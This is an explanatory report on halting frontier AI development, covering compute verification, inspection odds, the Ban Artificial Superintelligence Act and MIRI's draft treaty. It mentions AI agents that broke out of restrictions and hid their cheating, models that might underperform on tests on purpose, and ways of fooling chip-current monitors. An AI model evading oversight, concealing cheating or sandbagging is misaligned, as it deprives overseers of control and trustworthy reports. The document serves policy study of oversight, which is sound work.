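# Verifying and halting AI development: bans, monitoring, credentials, incident reports and shutdown

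## What it takes to stop AI development, and how the tools are judged

Halting AI development means stopping some class of work on AI systems, such as all training of models above a set size, either temporarily or permanently. Pacing is a milder aim that lets AI capabilities keep growing, but more slowly. Shutdown applies to systems already running, and ranges from stopping a single AI agent to switching off a whole data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons why governments might want the ability to halt. People could lose control of AI systems, malicious actors could misuse them, an arms race could lead to war, and a few people could use AI to gain extreme power.

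In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked all AI laboratories to pause training the strongest systems for six months. In September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow training. Both companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused such regulation.

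### From chip to released model

Making a frontier model starts with specialised chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. Chips differ in strength, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A halt at this stage could mean capping chip production or, as researchers proposed in October 2026, making only chips that run existing models and cannot efficiently train new ones. Governments could also inspect data centres or switch them off.

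The next stage is training, in which the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many small steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that last weeks or months and involve thousands or millions of these steps. The computing work, or compute, is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours, and rules on training often cap the number of FLOP. After the main run, the developer trains the model further, for example to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. This further training can make an existing model more capable without another run of the original size, and Barnett and colleagues treat the power to restrict it as a separate capacity.

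The developer may then use the model internally well before any customer has access to it. OpenAI reported in February 2026, in a passage that the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes, that its team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones. Internal use of this kind is a first step towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build the next. In full RSI, no human takes part. A limit at this stage would restrict what a developer may do with its own unreleased model.

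The last point is release, when the developer either sells access and keeps the weights on its own machines or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Either way, people then run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Governments can still step in after release. The June 2026 commentary *What Should Be Done* recounts how the US administration revoked public access to Fable, which was Anthropic's latest model at the time, over security fears.

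A late stop undoes less than an early one, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, and Shavit warns that copies can spread unnoticed. This is one reason so many proposals focus on chips and training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier training requires compute, in amounts that have doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and that large-scale use of compute is detectable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours a halt, but its *Summary* of a longer study of verification concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

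### Rule, evidence and response

Any halt needs a rule, a way to find evidence of a breach, and a response. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, describes a hypothetical agreement with all three. In it, the United States and China would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute unless the developer declares it and accepts monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access when something looks wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

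Most of the technical work has gone into the middle part, verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another keeps a rule without having to trust its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that large clusters are used as their owners declare, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on known machines or in hidden data centres.

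Outsiders can see only some of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of it on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even when outsiders find a data centre, they may not know who rents the chips inside, because those deals are sometimes secret, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by how much they demand of the inspected country. Some need little or no access, some need the country's consent, and some need rules on the hardware itself. Shavit would count an inspected party's refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

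Most of the tools now under discussion supply one or two of the three parts:

- A legal ban is a rule, usually with penalties attached. A ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), for example, forbids AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, but someone still has to find the people building it.
- Deterrence is chiefly a response: one state threatens to sabotage another's AI project, and relies on its own intelligence services for evidence.
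- Credentials are evidence in the form of checkable statements, usually signed and revocable, that a chip, run, person or firm has a stated property or permission. A chip can produce one about itself with a secret key stored in its hardware (attestation), and if the chip will not run without a valid licence, withdrawing the licence is also a response.
- Telemetry, meaning measurements sent continuously from machines, is evidence of what the chips are doing. Company logs can serve the same end: Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to record the chip-hours behind every workload.
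- Inspectors gather evidence in person. Some would be embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company.
- Incident reports bring evidence after something has gone wrong.
- Shutdown is a response.
- Limits on RSI are rules about how developers may use AI to build its successors.

### A worked example: catching a forbidden training run

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer secretly starts one on 50,000 chips. Each chip does an effective 4×10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40% of the peak of about 10^15 that Shavit gives for an H100. Together the chips do 2×10^19 FLOP per second and finish the run in 5×10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

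An inspector checks once a week, and each check has a 20% chance of exposing the run. One way to get that figure is to examine a single random chip each week from a stock of 250,000, of which 50,000 are working on the run, provided that every chip keeps an honest record. Eight checks fit into 58 days. All eight fail with probability 0.8^8, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83, or about 83%.

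To reach 90% in the same eight weeks, each check would need a 25% chance instead of 20%.

Discovering the run in week eight is of little use because it is nearly over by then. If the authorities need three weeks to confirm a finding and cut the power, only the first five checks come early enough, and the chance of stopping the run before it finishes falls to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

The same cluster completes a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so a developer could start it after one weekly visit and finish long before the next. Inspectors might still find traces afterwards, and Shavit's design depends on these. Chips save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. But small runs occupy few chips, so the sample seldom includes one that was used. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors must examine to have a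 90% chance of detecting a violation within 30 days, if the owner has 100,000 H100s and the run reaches at least twice the permitted size. They need to examine 60 chips a year if the limit is about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, but around 24,300 if it is the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model (about 3×10^23 FLOP).

The 83% also assumes that the eight checks are independent, so that a failure one week makes failure the next week no more likely. That assumption may well be false. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how it can fail. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one AI chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and built a monitor that flags anything unlike those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson then left idle time out of the recordings that teach the monitor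 what permitted work looks like, but kept it in the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on permitted work, so repeating the check would not have helped.

Suppose, in the example, that there is a 50% chance that a flaw of this kind has kept the monitor from detecting anything from the start, and that a monitor without the flaw has a 40% chance of detecting the run each week. A single check still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of eight checks detects the run is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^8), or about 49%. More checks cannot raise it above 50%.

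Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training in front of it. This exposed the fault over idle time, but Kimpson also found a way to corrupt the threshold without failing the test. A more reliable remedy is to combine kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail together, so that a whistleblower could still report training hidden by a corrupted current recording. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

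### Beyond the odds of detection

A tool can find breaches quickly and still be unusable, or useless against the danger that matters. The first thing to assess is coverage, meaning which stage of development the tool applies to, which companies or countries, and above what size. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips are running only permitted models from checks that training stays within agreed limits. Training checks are probably harder to build, but they would let some training continue, so the choice of tool partly determines what kind of halt is possible.

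The number of false alarms grows with the number of chips monitored. Kimpson's monitor, using sound recordings, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is thin evidence for a rate, but if each of 50,000 separately monitored chips had that rate, inspectors would face about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

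Past inspections also gave inspectors a chance to spy, and AI inspections do too. A monitor who checks a training run may learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute, or which sites do military work. War on the Rocks argues that better analysis both helps and worsens this problem, because the methods that expose a hidden run also reveal more secrets in innocent data.

Somebody, such as a court, a minister, an international body or the company itself, then has to decide that a breach has happened and order the response. Under the Trump administration's AI accord, for example, the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but a committee of each company's own board reviews compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The power to stop a data centre can also be abused, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring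 several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A developer can evade a limit on training by hiding a cluster, disguising training as permitted work, or splitting a run among many firms or smaller sites, and these methods call for different defences. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because they let a developer get a stronger model out of a run that obeys the limit. Since the developer has not broken the rule, the rule itself needs changing.

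The tools vary greatly in the resources they need. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that registering and inspecting chips would raise their price by a few percent. Shavit estimated in 2023 that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors if there were ten million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. FlashProve, a prototype that proves cryptographically which model produced a given reply, is much more demanding. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times per chip compared with ordinary use.

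Tools are also judged by whether they exist today. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to periodic data-centre inspections or whistleblower channels, but say that location tracking built into chips lacks even a working prototype. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances substantially. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged the technical tools still unready as of 1 December 2026 in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. On that view, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools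 allowed the data centres to switch back on.

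## A legal ban: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress that would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy ASI in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI below that level until a new federal department has written safety rules. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

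Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, as confirmed by their second press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming". The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both were still in committee after the November midterm elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, but Sanders plans to revive this one when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented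 threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Earlier calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Sanders cited it in support of an earlier bill (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). That bill, which he introduced on 25 March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026).

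A construction halt is easy to check because a new data centre is hard to hide, but companies could still train any model they liked in existing data centres. The September bill restricts the models themselves, which is closer to what worries its sponsors but much harder to inspect. Unlike the Statement, the bill makes the ban permanent, so even with scientific consensus and public support, Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

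### What the bill forbids, and who enforces it

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines ASI as an AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. A model that is mediocre at most work could therefore still qualify if it could overthrow a government. As Tom's Guide explains in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems.

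Casar also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. It is unclear how strictly the bill treats these characteristics, because Stan reports that the section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign, which is much milder than a ban.

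The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier worked example would reach that threshold in under six days. The pause would begin immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

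The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would supervise the destruction of any ASI and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

Such an order could take effect quickly, but only once somebody has noticed the problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, assigns monitoring to the department but names no tools for it, such as chip registers or workload records. A company hiding a training run would avoid scrutiny by not filing its plans. Even honest developers can be slow to notice problems. The sponsors point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out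 of their restrictions in July 2026. The pause also begins before the department exists, so federal prosecutors would presumably have to police it at first without the department's technical staff.

Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the Act. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build ASI. Companies could face forced dissolution, the loss of their charter and a permanent end to their business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

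### Whether the ban covers models already in use

The sponsors' summary of 3 September set a low bar for superintelligence, defining it as capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill, uses almost the same description for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50. Under the summary's wording, a developer could have broken the law with a model that was only as good as people at a wide range of work.

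By 23 September the wording had changed. The definition in the later release covers only a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so a model that only equals people no longer qualifies. A developer could also argue that the definition excludes a model that beats people at some things, such as programming, but not at most.

The revised wording still leaves a regulator with a lot to decide, including which humans to compare a model with and how to divide cognitive work into domains. Suppose the department defines 20 domains, and a model beats the typical professional in 12 of them but the best specialists in only 3. The model is illegal if the department compares it with typical professionals, whom it exceeds in 60% of domains, but legal if the department compares it with the best specialists, whom it exceeds in 15%. The result could also change if the department merged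 some domains or split others.

The 3 September summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. The later release and Stan's account of the definition both omit the phrase, though the bill itself may still contain it. The phrase could cover a developer undoing the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, switching off the filters around it, training it further on a particular skill, or giving it better tools. If the model's weights are published, outsiders could do much of this too.

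It is unclear how much work counts as "easily". Suppose a court drew the line at 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^23 FLOP, which the 50,000-chip cluster would finish in about 83 minutes. A developer could then be breaking the law with a model that was not yet superhuman but would become so with that much further training. But without some such phrase, a developer could build a superhuman model, put a filter in front of it and claim to comply. Supervised removal of dangerous capabilities has the same problem. If teaching a model to refuse counts as removal, the underlying ability may still be in the weights, where someone could recover it.

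The ban comes closest to covering existing products in its list of precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has considerable merit. The sponsors' release of 23 September claims that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents in the July breach tried to hide their cheating, which looks like a capacity to deceive humans. OpenAI's use of early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones looks at least a little like self-modification.

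The best reply is that the department could set levels for each trait. GPT-5.3-Codex helped engineers who remained in charge, and a rule could distinguish that from a system that rewrites itself unasked. A rule could likewise count help with weapons design only if it exceeds what a textbook offers by a set amount. Laws often set a broad standard and leave an agency to fill in the details. This defence of the bill is reasonable once the rules exist, but it is little help to a developer who has to decide before then whether a model is lawful. Until the department can run its own tests, the developer would also have to measure the model's traits itself.

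### Capability and compute as legal limits

The bill requires projects to pause based on how much compute they use, and bans systems based on what they can do. Compute has the great advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Outsiders can check the figure against chip and power records. Testers can measure a capability only once a model exists, and by then someone may have copied its weights. A developer could therefore build a banned system without meaning to. The tests may also understate what a model can do, since a system able to deceive humans might do badly on purpose.

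A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 8×10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 in three years, and soon afterwards a developer could build it without triggering the pause. Another bill in the U.S. Congress sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations but allows the responsible secretary to propose a replacement definition through a rule. Officials could then keep up with the technology without waiting for a new law, but they could also loosen the limit.

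A capability ban does not become outdated in this way, because it applies however little compute the developer used. It makes sense to combine the two, so that officials use compute to decide whose work to examine and tests to decide what is forbidden. The bill does roughly this, but the combination is weak below the compute threshold. If someone found a way to build ASI with less than 10^25 FLOP, the system would be illegal, but the rules for advanced AI would not have required anyone to tell the department about it.

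The British campaign group ControlAI has drafted a similar ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating ASI, and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

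### The case for a ban

Sanders bases his case largely on what the companies admit. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His office also points to past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model became too capable for their safeguards, and claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. A law would take the decision to stop away from companies that stand to lose business by stopping. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set its limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

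Some of the companies' employees agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements carry some weight because they come from people who know the work firsthand and whose employers stand to lose from a ban. They are evidence about the danger, but they have little bearing on whether officials could apply the bill's definitions.

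A former British defence secretary made a similar case in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, comparing the threat from superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war.

### Rivals abroad, lost benefits and state power

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They worry that China or another rival would carry on and overtake the United States. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban ASI, and would make it US policy to use export controls to keep others from building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has already drafted a treaty of this kind. But the American pause would start at once, without waiting for an international agreement.

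Supporters of a ban reply, more fundamentally, that nobody could use ASI as a weapon. The MP behind the British bill argues in PoliticsHome that no one would control a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If that is right, a country gains nothing by building one first. The objection about foreign rivals is considerably stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be controllable and useful to an army or an economy, so a country that stopped making such models could fall behind.

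The same distinction helps answer the objection that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of AI. Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. Sanders also sees value in AI for science and healthcare. Smaller models would fall outside the pause, and work on advanced ones could resume once the rules were in place. But the pause has no end date. If Congress underfunded the department, or a president was slow to staff it, a temporary pause could last for years. A president who disliked the pause might instead staff the department quickly and issue weak rules.

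The permanent ban gives up whatever good a safe ASI might do. TechRadar contrasts it with OpenAI's approach of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. Supporters can reply that Congress could repeal the ban if researchers solved the control problem. They can also argue that waiting unnecessarily would do less harm than going ahead by mistake, though this depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

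Finally, the bill would let one department decide which companies may build advanced AI, what their models may do, and, when it enforces the ban, whether a company survives. A president could use these powers against companies he disliked or to favour those that helped him. According to Forkast, the G20 Carolina Principles, which all G20 members endorsed on 1–2 September, recommend relying on existing regulators rather than creating new ones just for AI. In the Roll Call article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

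Sanders answers that a few unelected chief executives already hold this power. That is a good argument for some public control, but it leaves open how much a single department should have. The advisory board would help only if officials had to listen to it. Baker and colleagues' rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action would be a stronger safeguard. The ban also might not bind the government itself. The sponsors' summaries forbid any "person or entity" to build ASI, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. A bill meant to stop a military ASI project should name federal agencies.

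### The administration's resistance

President Trump opposes binding limits on AI. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He presents AI as a race with China that the United States is winning, and rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. He has also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If that usage spreads, the government's ordinary term for AI will also be the name of what the bill bans.

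Trump's administration prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Two of his officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and science adviser Michael Kratsios, co-hosted the G20 meeting that produced the Carolina Principles.

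In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on ASI. In the same elections, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres. Landes attributes these mainly to concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of public support for banning ASI. Even if the new Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

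## An international halt: the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt frontier AI development worldwide. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues (2025), all of whom work at MIRI. They argue that a halt has to cover the whole world because developers elsewhere could otherwise catch up. They roughly estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

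The treaty would forbid its members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) until researchers know how to do so safely, which may take decades. It defines ASI as an AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorised training above the treaty's compute limits would count as an attempt to build ASI, so officials would not have to prove that a model meets this definition. This avoids the arguments over "most domains" that could arise under the American bill, but it makes the treaty depend heavily on compute being a good measure of danger.

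### Two rivals in charge

The coalition would start with the United States and China. Their governments would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of counting chips, checking their use and adjusting the limits, and either government could veto its decisions.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, partly because only members could own large clusters of AI chips or buy chipmaking machines. Taiwan is a difficult case because it produces most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed political status. They suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

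### The limits on training

Developers could carry out any training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP unless the technical body made an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

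The general ceiling is only about three times the compute used for GPT-3 and a tenth of the level at which the Sanders bill's pause begins. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

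Even a training run of 10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3, would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre, and either could refuse. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Companies may find the approval requirement harder to accept than the ceiling, because it gives each country a veto over the other's medium-sized AI projects.

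### Why the cluster limit is sixteen chips

Developers could evade the limits on training by using unmonitored chips, so the treaty requires members to register and monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

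The number comes from how long a forbidden run would take. At an effective 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, the rate in the earlier worked example, 16 chips together do 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second. To reach the ceiling they need

10^24 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds, or about five years.

Sixteen H100 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days by this estimate. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the number of operations an H100 can do per second. They suppose that a developer achieves half of that higher peak, or about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. Sixteen chips then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. These more cautious figures are the better basis for a treaty, since a cheat would presumably use the fastest method available.

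Two years is a long time to keep an illegal project secret, and the resulting model would be far behind today's best. But the cluster limit does much less to enforce the lower ceiling on further training. Sixteen chips could perform 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model in about 73 days. A small group could therefore download a strong model and break the treaty within a few months on hardware it never had to register, though the limited memory of 16 chips would make this difficult with the largest models.

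Someone could also link many small clusters. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly, or in 73 days if slow connections wasted 90% of their speed. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, including research on training across distant sites.

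### Registering the chips and watching them

Within 120 days, each member would have to find all its clusters above the limit, move them to declared sites and send the technical body a register listing the location, type and number of chips. Members would then update their registers at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

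A more detailed timetable in the same document gives small clusters much longer than 120 days. It starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could train a forbidden model fastest. The training times below come from Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
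| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The deadlines roughly match the time that a cluster of exactly 1,000, 100 or 16 chips needs for a forbidden run. They are too long for clusters just below each of these sizes. An owner of 99 chips could wait until the second year to register them, but could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 118 days. The 120-day deadline in the treaty's own text would nearly close this gap, if governments could meet it.

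Once the chips are at declared sites, inspectors would check continuously that owners use them only for permitted work. The draft lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, security features in the chips, and rerunning declared computations to see whether the results match. The technical body could also restrict how fast chips exchange data, because training across many chips requires far more data exchange than inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

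If the technical body decides that these methods cannot give enough assurance at a site, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This rule makes the treaty much more practical, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off without new technology and without learning what they were used for. But the owner also loses the permitted uses, such as running existing chatbots, so the treaty would stop more ordinary AI use if the verification tools were worse.

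### Finding undeclared sites

None of these checks applies to chips that a government or company has hidden. Scher and Thiergart advise investigators to trace the chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Investigators could collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and compare the chips sold with the chips at declared sites.

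The comparison would start with a large gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could finish a forbidden training run in under three hours. China is also developing its own chip industry, and foreign investigators may have less complete records of the chips it makes.

Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a clear heat signature. The chips alone draw about 7 megawatts. An owner could hide the site inside something else that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the smelters. An owner could also bury the power lines, but this would take a long time and satellites could see the digging.

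Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. For the smaller sites, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records and information from people. Police could pose as black-market buyers, and officials could interview the technicians who build data centres and install their cooling.

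Whistleblowers matter most when a government is cheating, because its own police will not look for the chips. Even a secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may fear artificial superintelligence. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents them from reporting a breach, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and offer them asylum. These protections would be less useful in a country that whistleblowers cannot easily leave.

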